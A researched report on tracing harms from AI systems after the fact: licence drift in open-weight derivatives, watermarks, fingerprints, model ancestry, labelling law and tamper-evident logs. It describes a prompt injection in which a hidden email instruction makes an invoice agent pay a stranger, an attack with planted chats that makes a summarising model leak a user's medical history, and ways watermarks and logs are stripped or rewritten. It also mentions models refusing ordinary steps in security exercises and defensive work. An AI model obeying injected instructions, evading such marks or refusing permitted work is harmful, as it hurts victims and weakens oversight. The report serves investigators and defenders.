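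Tse and colleagues recommend that a model's documentation state whether the model uses extended reasoning, whether safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains. This would help with misaligned models, because anyone who later finds a reasoning trace on a private server would know a little more about how to read it.

### How use restrictions fade

The maker of a derivative decides what to write about it and can leave out anything the original developer said. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues measured this loss for licence terms that forbid harmful uses. They collected data on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They extracted 1,033,781 links between a model and the one it came from, using the repositories' tags, descriptions and names.

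To find restrictions, Xu and colleagues wrote a program that scores each licence's text for signs such as prohibitions near words about weapons or surveillance. They tested it on 200 licence texts that a person and a language model had also labelled. When the program flagged a restriction, it was right 96% of the time, and it found 91% of the restrictions. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with restrictions, up to ten steps away.

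The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about a fifth would show one after three steps. A restriction that no longer appears may still be legally binding, but someone who reads only the public page would not know about it.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the public evidence was enough to decide what restrictions applied to each model. It was not enough if licence information was missing for the model or any of its ancestors, or if the model was merged from parents with conflicting terms and there was no explanation of how the conflict had been resolved. After one step, the evidence was sufficient for only 38% of models. The figure was above half at some points between two and four steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven.

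The "governance horizon" is the number of derivation steps at which the share of descendants with sufficient evidence drops to 20% or less, which is seven. With a cut-off of 30%, the horizon is six steps, and with 40% it is only one. The seven-step figure is too reassuring, because evidence is already insufficient for most direct descendants. The first steps also matter most in practice, since only 7% of downloads go to models two or more derivations deep, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

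Other studies also find that licences drift towards looser terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that licences within a family of models tend to change from restrictive to permissive. *Don't Trust the Label* finds that permissive licences survive the whole length of a supply chain 95.1% of the time, while every type that imposes obligations survives less than 7% of the time. Merging may contribute a little. Among merged models with at least one restricted parent, Xu and colleagues found permissive licences on 6.6% of those whose parents' licences conflicted and 4.5% of those whose parents were all restricted. They could not rule out that differences in the models' ages explain some of this gap.

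Ordinary software does better. Xu and colleagues started with strictly licensed packages for the programming language Python and scored the licences of the packages that depend on them. Average strictness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 in two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. They attribute this to packages listing their dependencies in a standard form that computers can read. The comparison is loose because it measures how strict licences are, not whether evidence is missing, but it suggests that openness alone doesn't cause the collapse.

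#### Would a platform rule help?

Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if Hugging Face filled in missing licences. Under one rule, a model received the strictest terms found among its ancestors. When the platform applied this rule to half of the models with missing information, the horizon barely moved, because many of them had no ancestor with a known licence. Under another rule, every selected model had to declare a licence and was labelled restricted if nothing was known about its ancestors. This moved the average horizon to 8.5 steps when applied to half of the models, and to 19.8 steps when applied to three-quarters.

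Part of that improvement comes from how "settled" is defined. A model of unknown origin counts as settled once the platform labels it restricted, even though nobody has learned anything new about it. The label may discourage misuse, but an investigator can't use it to find out where the model came from.

A registry that stored the parent's file hash whenever someone uploaded a derivative would be more useful. Xu and colleagues propose registries that record a model's ancestry regardless of what its maker discloses. They recovered over a million links from public information, so many makers do name the parent. But their method sometimes found a parent where there was none, and it could not include private derivatives. If a maker doesn't name the parent, an investigator would have to recover the ancestry from the weights.

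### Anyone can rerun the model

Open weights make it much easier to test a model during an investigation. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could not run OpenAI's main model. With an open-weight model, the victim, a court's expert or a university can download the version in question and start testing it the same day. They don't need the developer's cooperation, and the developer can't limit which questions they ask.

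They can also study the model's internals, because they have its weights. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. In a July 2026 evaluation, NIST found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. NIST added that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, whatever the test results.

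Rerunning a derivative model and its parent on the same input can show who introduced a fault. Suppose the accounting program's maker had fine-tuned an open-weight model to handle invoices. An investigator could give both versions the email with the hidden instruction a few hundred times. If only the fine-tuned version paid the stranger, the fault probably came from the maker's training. If both did, the original model has the fault too, and it may affect thousands of other products built on that model.

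Besides the published weights, the investigator needs the email, the system prompt, the scaffolding and the settings, all of which may exist only on the firm's computer. A large model is also expensive to run. At an assumed $3 an hour each, the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $4,600 a day. Nobody can technically stop the test, but Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise to refrain from legal action against good-faith safety researchers, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Victims should download and hash a copy of the model before anyone takes the original page down.

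### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights see the missing central log as a benefit. For a lawyer with confidential files or a doctor with patients' records, a model that sends no usage records to anyone is a reason to use AI at all. Tse and colleagues list local use among the main benefits, for data that must stay on the premises and for places without a reliable internet connection. Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, and they prevent a few companies and countries from deciding who may use AI and for what.

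Supporters also argue that defenders need models that no company can withhold. During the July intrusion, commercial models refused to process the attack material, and Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

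Both could be right about different organisations. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up analysis agents during an attack, and a small hospital probably does not have such staff. But the incident shows that a victim may need an open-weight model to read its own evidence.

Running a model locally can leave a better record than using a hosted service, if the user keeps one. When the patient asked about ibuprofen, four organisations held pieces of the evidence, and each might have deleted its part. If her clinic had run an open-weight model on its own server, it could have kept her question, the medication list, the answer and the hash of the weights in one place. Her medical details would have stayed inside the clinic, and nobody would have had to match a patient number to a request. The clinic would need to switch on logging and protect the server. It would also hold all the evidence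 about its own mistake, so a patient who suspected a cover-up would have no outside copy to check against the clinic's.

### When only the victim has evidence

Unlike the clinic, which has reasons to keep a log, someone who uses a local model to attack others has reasons to destroy theirs. Until the police find the attacker's computer, the only evidence may be on the victims' machines.

If a private group had run the agents in the Hugging Face case on its own hardware, there would have been no second investigation to match with the first. Hugging Face could still have reconstructed what the agents did, but it would almost certainly not have learned why, because the explanation was in their reasoning.

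If the police seize a computer, it may contain the weights, saved conversations and the program's logs. The hash of the weights file can then identify the model, and an expert can rerun it to see whether it behaves as the victims' records suggest. Victims can help by copying affected machines before cleaning them and by recording the exact times of events. They should also save any messages or code the attacker's system left behind, since text the model wrote may be the only clue to which model it was.

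## Identifying the model from its outputs or its weights

When nobody kept a log, an investigator may have only the text a model produced. In the invoice case, that could be the email with the hidden instruction, which the attacker may have used a model to write. The investigator would want to know whether AI wrote the email, which model it was, which base model that model descends from, and who asked for the email. People use the word "provenance" for all of these questions, but a method for answering one may be useless for the others.

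| Question | What can answer it | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI make this? | Watermark, signed metadata | The detector and its key, or the original file |
| Which model made it? | Watermark whose key belongs to one model, signed metadata, fingerprint | The same, or samples from each candidate model |
| Which base model does this model descend from? | Comparison of weights or outputs | The weights, or the ability to send prompts to both models |
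| Who made the request? | Account records; occasionally a watermark key unique to one customer | Help from a company that served the user |

A watermark is a hidden signal that a developer adds to a model's output. A fingerprint is a pattern that identifies a model, whether it arose naturally or the developer trained it in.

### How a text watermark works

A language model picks the next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and favouring those with high scores. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes how the best-known text watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, changes these scores. Before each token, a program combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list". It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then picks as usual. The list keeps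 changing, so a reader notices nothing, but over a long text green tokens appear more often than they would without the watermark.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count. Let T be the number of tokens in the text, G the number that are green, and γ (gamma) the fraction of the vocabulary on each green list. In unmarked text, each token has a probability γ of being green, so the expected count is γT and the standard deviation is √(γ(1−γ)T). The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above the expected one:

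z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T).

Suppose the email has 200 tokens and γ is 0.25. An unmarked email would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the investigator counts 80, z is 30/6.1, or about 4.9. Assuming a normal distribution, about one in two million unmarked texts would score that high.

That is strong evidence if the investigator already suspected the email, but weaker if the email turned up in a mass search. A mail provider that scanned ten million unmarked emails at this threshold would expect about five false matches. The bell curve underestimates false matches this far from the average, and an exact binomial calculation gives about 22. Both figures assume that each token is an independent draw, which is not true when phrases repeat.

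Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. If 40% of the tokens are green, as in this example, z is about 0.35√T, so a 50-token message scores only 2.4. An unmarked message would score at least that high about once in 140 times. Detection is even harder for the agent's payment order, because it consists of a payee, an amount and an account number, and the model can't swap a digit for a green one. Watermarks can therefore help with emails and reports, but hardly at all with the tool calls an agent uses to spend money or delete files.

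### What editing does to the mark

In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) tested several watermarks under the same conditions. The models wrote 200-token continuations of 500 news texts, and the researchers set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. The table gives the share of marked texts that each detector caught with Qwen3-4B as the model. SynthID is Google's watermark, and MarkTune is the researchers' own, which they train into the model's weights.

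| Watermark | Unedited | A fifth of tokens deleted | Light automatic paraphrase | Heavy automatic paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, milder of two settings | 96% | 33% | 14% | 3% |
| SynthID | 99% | 89% | 58% | 7% |
| MarkTune | 96% | 48% | 85% | 25% |

None of these watermarks reliably survived a thorough rewrite. People can also remove marks on purpose, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text or that a particular model didn't. A mark is most likely to remain when the user had no reason to hide, so watermarks are more useful for investigating accidents than crimes.

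The 1% false alarm rate is also much too high for searching large collections. If one email in 1,000 came from a model with SynthID, fewer than one in ten of the emails the detector flagged would be from that model. The investigator can set a stricter threshold, but then needs longer texts to reach it.

### Signed metadata

Signed metadata is a statement, attached to a file, about how the file was made. The best-known kind is content credentials, which follow an open standard called C2PA. For example, the software that creates an image records which tool made it and when, computes a hash of the image, and signs the whole statement with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the image since then, its hash no longer matches the one in the statement.

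A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a high z-score because nobody can produce one by luck. The false-positive rate is practically zero unless someone has stolen the key or the signer lied. The signed statement can also include the model's name and version, which a simple watermark cannot carry.

The statement is easily lost because it is stored alongside the content. Screenshots don't include it, many websites remove it from uploaded files, and text loses it when someone pastes it into an email. If the attacker had sent the bookkeeper a forged invoice as an image, the investigator would need the original file from the mail server, not a screenshot.

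Signed metadata and the ordinary green-list watermark both depend on software that runs alongside the model. A company that hosts the model can run that software on every request. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run open weights on their own machines can leave it out, which makes it harder to attribute an output after an incident.

### Marks inside open weights

Researchers have therefore tried to put the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces marked text whatever software runs it. But people who download a model often change it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether five such watermarks would survive common changes to Llama-2-7B, a model released by Meta. For each change, they generated 100 texts of 200 tokens and allowed a 5% false positive rate.

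Compression did little to reduce detection. Four of the five marks stayed above 90% detection when the researchers stored the weights less precisely (quantization). They tested only four marks against pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and three stayed above 90% even with half the weights set to zero. But after only 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text, detection fell to between 9% and 48%. The lowest figure is barely distinguishable from the 5% that unmarked text would give.

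Fine-tuning on maths problems did less damage to the marks in general text, with detection between 18% and 87% after 500 steps. Marks fade fastest in the subject the fine-tuning covers. This is a problem for investigators, because a company normally fine-tunes a model on the task it will use it for. The maker of the accounting program could erase the mark from its invoice emails without knowing it existed.

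Newer watermarks start out stronger, but fine-tuning still weakens them. MarkTune kept more of its signal than two older watermarks after 1,500 steps of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains only a small add-on to the model. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* that ordinary fine-tuning cut the detection rate from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects, at a 1% false-positive rate.

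Their own work deals with merging, which people have used to make more than 40,000 of the models on Hugging Face. While training the mark into a model, they repeatedly blend the model with an unmarked copy and adjust the marked model so that the blend keeps the mark. With one common merging method, this raised the detection rate by an average of 25 percentage points. It did not hurt the model's other abilities much, so a developer who wants a mark has good reason to train it this way.

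#### OpenStamp

Bakshi and colleagues designed OpenStamp to resist fine-tuning better than earlier watermarks. They change only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into scores for the next token, so that the model favours a different set of tokens (a "green list") depending on the context. In their tests on watermarked models that had not been modified further, the detector caught at least 99% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

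A harder test came in November 2026. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, used texts of only 64 tokens and a fixed threshold. These are the shares of marked texts that the detector caught:

| Change to the model | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Pruning of 30% of weights | 90.8% | 85.6% |
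| 500 steps of LoRA fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.6% |

The detector raised no false alarms on 500 unmarked texts from each model, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.8%. But those texts came from the original models, and the rate might exceed that for emails that people wrote. OpenStamp's score compares how likely a text is under the marked and the unmarked model, and Bakshi and colleagues warn that the typical score of unmarked text varies with its source.

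Fine-tuning weakened the signal but did not destroy it. A random text from the fine-tuned Llama model still scored higher than a random unmarked text 97.5% of the time. A lower threshold would catch many of the missed texts but cause more false alarms. An investigator with several texts from one source could also combine their scores. Shekhar and colleagues derived an upper limit on the chance of a miss, but it was 100% in all eight cases, so it does not yet guarantee any rate of detection.

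Another practical drawback of OpenStamp is that its detector needs the original, unmarked weights. The developer has to keep these secret, because anyone with both versions could work out the mark. The developer therefore runs the detector, and an investigator has to trust the developer's answer even when the developer's own model is under suspicion. If the developer goes out of business, the mark can't be read unless someone preserves the original weights and the key. The method also can't help with models whose unmarked weights are already public.

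### Recognising a model without a watermark

Models have habits of vocabulary, grammar and layout that can identify them. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave 799 open-ended prompts to one model from each of eight families, including Claude, Gemini and Llama. They trained a simple classifier to identify which model wrote each answer and tested it on prompts it had not seen. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Accuracy was 72% after another model paraphrased the whole text, and 56% when the researchers also trimmed the beginning and end and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation.

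For ordinary texts, classification holds up better under rewording than most of the watermarks do. It is much weaker evidence, though, because the classifier attributed almost one in five unedited texts to the wrong model. It also had to choose one of the eight models, so it would name one of them even if a ninth model or a person had written the text. An investigator would need another way to rule out other possible sources.

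Closely related models are harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy ranged from 61% to 72%, compared with 50% by chance. If accuracy on each text were 66% and errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 texts would be right about 95% of the time. An investigator rarely has 25 texts from an attacker, but a customer who suspects that a supplier has quietly switched models could collect them in an afternoon. Modarres and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply on tightly constrained writing tasks, which probably include routine emails about invoices.

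#### Secret prompts

A developer can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an early version of this method and reported that the fingerprint lasted through extensive fine-tuning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its fingerprints survived quantization and fine-tuning. In *R-CoT* (2026), the secret prompt changes the model's reasoning. After fine-tuning on maths problems, the researchers still detected this change at least 95.7% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and more than 98% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B.

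These fingerprints probably survive fine-tuning better than text watermarks because ordinary fine-tuning data never includes the secret prompt, so it doesn't teach the model a different response. If the response is long and strange enough, an unrelated model should almost never produce it by chance.

But a secret prompt only works on a running model, so it can't identify the author of an existing email. If the maker of the accounting program refused to say which model it used, the investigator could type the prompt into the program and see what came back. The developer has to supply the prompt, which becomes much less useful once it is public, because anyone could then train another model to give the same answer.

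### Working out a model's ancestry

An investigator who finds that a derivative caused the harm often needs to identify the model it came from, because other derivatives of the same parent may have the same fault. Model pages often omit this information. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent. The weights are better evidence, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly.

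Investigators can detect that two models are related from outputs alone, even if the suspect model is available only through an API. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied a test by Nikolic and colleagues to 176 models from 16 families. The test identified 146 of the 160 true descendants (91%) and wrongly matched only one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. It doesn't show which of two related models came first, which an investigator needs to know to decide who introduced a fault.

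#### Which model came first?

To find the direction, Li and colleagues compare the two models with a third from the same family, which they call a witness. They treat each model's weights as a point in space. If A and B are the two models and W is the witness, they calculate

overlap(A; B, W) = (B − A)·(W − A) / (|B − A| |W − A|).

Model A's overlap is the cosine of the angle between the direction from A to B and the direction from A to W. Model B's overlap is calculated the same way from B, using the directions to A and W. The model with the lower overlap is probably the parent.

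A two-dimensional example shows why. If the parent is at (0, 0) and its two children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions from the parent to the children form a right angle, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are 45° apart, so their cosine is 0.71. The same geometry applies to real models, which have billions of dimensions, because separate fine-tuning runs tend to move in unrelated directions. The average overlap was 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from the child.

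With one witness, the method correctly identified which model was the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs. When Li and colleagues quantized only the child, it got 794 of 800 decisions right. It also correctly placed most merges of two siblings below their common ancestor. The method needs the weights of at least three family members, and Li and colleagues did not test it against deliberate tampering. They scored it against parentage listed on Hugging Face's pages, some of which may be wrong.

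#### False accusations

Bin Adil and Aamir avoided that problem by using 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent models elsewhere. Their tool compares a sample of each model's weights with known base models. The sample is 100–300 megabytes, while the full weights of a medium-sized model are about 15 gigabytes. The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among its eight candidates, and it made no false match in 107 difficult comparisons.

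Zero errors in 107 tries is a good result, but the test is so small that the true error rate could still be almost 3%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 2,900 false accusations if someone scanned every model on Hugging Face once. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, and their tool returns no parent when the evidence is unclear.

The tool can also estimate what went into a merge. Most merging methods produce something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. The same average applies to any sample of those weights, so the tool can solve for the proportions from a sample. In one test, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions. If a merged invoice agent behaved badly, the investigator would have a list of parents to run on the same email.

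A similarity score can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir note that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

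The result can also depend on which measure of similarity is used. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that one widely used measure of weight similarity fell almost to zero after researchers removed whole parts of Llama-2-7B. An investigator who used only that measure would have wrongly concluded that the smaller model did not come from Llama-2-7B. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake of treating a high score by itself as proof of where a model came from. It recommends checking scores against release records and having a person review them.

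Comparing weights also can't detect distillation, because the new model is trained to imitate the old one without inheriting any of its weights. A watermark may detect it. Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model to imitate a marked one, and it picked up most of the mark. However, the two models had the same architecture, and the unmarked model was trained on the marked model's full probabilities. A company that distils a rival's model through an API usually sees only the text.

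### Who made the request

An investigator who has identified the model still doesn't know who used it. If anyone has the user's name, it is in the account records of the companies between the developer and the user. For a downloaded model, the most that exists may be a record of who downloaded a copy.

A watermark could narrow the search if the developer gave every licensed customer a copy with a different key. Zhao and colleagues found that text made with one key set off the detector for another about as often as unmarked text did. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a developer with 5,000 customers would match a single email to about 50 wrong customers. At the threshold in the 200-token example, it would expect about 0.01 wrong matches, even by the stricter binomial calculation.

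The key would identify the customer's copy but not who used it, which might have been an employee or a thief. It would also let the developer recognise anything the customer published with the model, including things that are none of the developer's business. That may be acceptable for a few partners testing a dangerous model, but it would be a serious intrusion for an ordinary accounting firm.

### What the law requires

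Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark most of that content in a way that software can read. Systems released on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply from that date, and older ones by December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover this requirement.

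The Commission published a Code of Practice in June with practical steps for complying. It is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Article 50(2) requires the mark to reveal that content is artificial, but not to name the model or version. It also doesn't require the provider to keep a log of what it marked or left unmarked.

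China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, are more useful to investigators. Besides visible labels, they require a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if its terms make the user responsible for labelling, but it must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months. With the 60-day average delay assumed earlier, about 95% of such logs would still exist when someone noticed the harm.

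California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025, applies from August 2, 2026 to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Where feasible, a hidden mark in the generated content must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer a free detection tool, which must not reveal personal information it finds in the content. If the provider learns that a company licensing its system has disabled the marks, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

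The California act covers images, video and audio, but not text, so it would not apply to the email that fooled the invoice agent. It also has no equivalent of China's six-month log. An investigator could use the identifier in a forged video to locate the request that produced it on the provider's servers, provided the investigator asked before the provider deleted the record.

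## Ways to keep evidence while exposing less

Providers could preserve such records by keeping everyone's full conversations for a year, but an attacker could steal that archive and a court could demand it. Customers also object to much shorter periods. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 after Anthropic required 30 days of retention for it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on it to avoid exposing its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Several techniques preserve part of the evidence while exposing less text to fewer people.

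### Storing less of the text

The least a provider can usefully keep is metadata, such as the time, account, model version, message lengths, tool names and error codes. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends such counts for finding unusual cases, but its example shows how little they explain. Some models had done unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity exercises, and the researchers found by reading transcripts that models had refused to take key steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught only a few of these refusals, because the models phrased them in many ways. Metadata alone could have shown at most that some runs stopped early.

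For an agent, a few extra fields make metadata much more useful. "Payment tool, 10:01" would hardly help the bookkeeper, but the payee and amount would. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. Metadata can also be sensitive. A record that someone wrote to a mental-health app at 3 a.m. every night for a month reveals a lot, even without the text.

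Pseudonymisation replaces the user's name with a code and keeps the list matching codes to names separate. The hashed identifiers that some API customers send work in a similar way. An investigator can follow one person's requests over months and needs the list only to find out who the person is. But the text of the requests may also identify the person. Suppose a user mentions being a dentist with a particular illness in a town of 20,000. If one person in 1,000 is a dentist and one in 200 has the illness, the town would have about 20 dentists, and the expected number with the illness by chance would be 0.1. A dentist there who has the illness is therefore very probably the user.

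Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) applies a stricter standard, taken from draft European guidelines, to published usage data. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, match information held elsewhere about the same person, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. A long conversation stored under a code could easily fail all three tests.

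Redaction removes names, addresses and account numbers before storage. In the invoice case, it would remove the stranger's account number, which links the payment to the email. The software can limit this loss by replacing each number with its own label and reusing that label wherever the number appears. If "ACCOUNT-7" appears in both the email and the payment order, an investigator can trace the payee to the email without learning the number.

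Risk-tiered retention, in which a provider keeps flagged text for longer than the rest, depends on accurate flags. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second model's judgement. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of one group of conversations, which involved unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Anthropic may have improved its classifiers in the two years since, but errors of this kind would lead a provider to keep some people's CVs for years and delete evidence of real harm on the normal schedule.

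### Summaries written by a model

A provider can also keep a description of how people use its model and discard the conversations. In Clio, a system Tamkin and colleagues built at Anthropic, a model reads each conversation and notes its topic, leaving out private details. Software groups similar topics and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group. A final check removes summaries that still contain private information, and analysts see only the rest.

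Clio recovered the known topics in almost 20,000 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so ten million would cost about $4,900.

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group size or the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. This version therefore protects users mainly by limiting who can see the results. Anthropic used it to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and a network of accounts that produced keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation in the network broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

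Someone outside the company may also be able to extract private information from the summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats in a local copy of Clio. These chats instructed the summarising model to reveal what a target user had said. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false answers. The targets' medical chats were artificial.

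Researchers at Imperial College London later tried for two weeks to identify users from summaries that Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. They worked from the finished summaries, so their result does not rule out an attack with planted chats. Random sampling is probably the better protection. If Anthropic analysed one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 50,000 chats to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own chat would have only a 0.1% chance of being there. An investigation that analysed all the traffic from one suspicious week would not have this protection.

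*Urania* (2025) proposes a system similar to Clio that uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. This gives a stronger guarantee than Clio's layers of filters, but it also makes the summaries nearly useless for investigating what happened to one person.

Summaries are weak evidence. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories of conversations, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. For example, if a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. An investigator should treat a summary as a lead and check it against the text while the text still exists.

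### Limiting who can open the log

Other techniques keep the full text but restrict access to it. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores the text and receives the alerts. The customer has to find staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes.

Even if a company promises that its employees can't read a log, its software may still be able to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that the software has to decrypt the text to scan it. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their systems for customer-held data, neither had explained how this would work, published an independent audit, or said whether a court could order the disclosure of a customer's logs in a lawsuit against the AI company.

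#### Split keys

A provider could encrypt the log and divide the key among several parties, so that no party can open the log alone. In a common method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives one point on the line. Suppose the key is 42 and the line rises by 17 at each step. The developer gets the point (1, 59), the customer gets (2, 76) and an independent body gets (3, 93). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point is not enough, because many lines with different keys pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so a single point reveals nothing about the key.

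If each of three parties has a 5% chance of losing its share of the key, and the losses are independent, at least two shares survive 99.3% of the time. With only two parties, both shares are needed, and both survive 90% of the time. The drawback of adding a third share is that any two parties can secretly agree to open the log. Split keys are an old idea, but using them for AI conversation logs is still only a proposal.

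#### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in memory that even the machine's owner cannot inspect, and can sign a statement containing the program's hash. An auditor who has examined the program can use the statement to confirm that the provider is running that exact version. The program might scan conversations and release only the category and severity of anything it finds.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, suggest also using secure hardware to prove that an agent's actions pass through an unmodified recorder. They leave this for future work and warn that a stolen signing key or a way around the protected program could defeat it. Secure hardware would also make investigations less flexible, because each new question might require a new program that the auditor must approve.

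### Hash chains

None of these techniques shows whether someone changed a log later. A hash chain does. If r(i) is the i-th entry in the log and H is a hash function, the software computes

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i)),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash covers its own entry and the previous hash, and so indirectly covers every earlier entry.

A toy version shows how this works. Start with 1. For each payment, multiply the previous hash by 31, add the payment in pounds, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Suppose someone later changes the second payment from £9,000 to £900:

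| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Altered payment | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | 151 | £120 | 151 |
| 2 | £9,000 | 720 | £900 | 596 |
| 3 | £75 | 461 | £75 | 605 |

If the firm's accountant noted the final hash, 461, on the day, the altered log's final hash will not match it. If nobody outside kept a hash, the person who changed the payment can recompute the chain and present 151, 596 and 605 as the original. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that logs under the operator's control still require everyone to trust the operator.

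The toy example is also easy to cheat, because changing the third payment to £928 brings the final hash back to 461. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps. A related design, Certificate Transparency, now protects billions of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Checking one entry does not require the whole log. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

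Recording agents' actions this way takes little computing or storage. The full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested took about 48 millionths of a second and stored 512 bytes per action, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. A million actions a day would therefore need about 48 seconds of computing and half a gigabyte of storage.

They also tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The basic chain caught nine of the edits but missed the one to the last entry, because in their version each entry stores only the hash of the entry before it. Sealing entries in batches of 100 closed this gap. To catch an operator who shows different logs to different people, they also had to publish each batch's hash, which they did on a public blockchain. They estimate this costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions. At one action per second, an attacker who takes over the machine could still rewrite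 up to the last 100 seconds of entries.

A hash chain doesn't have to keep private text forever. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes and the outcome of each decision, so the chain can still be verified. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of 1,000 can receive just three keys. But a court that obtains the key for a whole batch can open all 100 entries in it.

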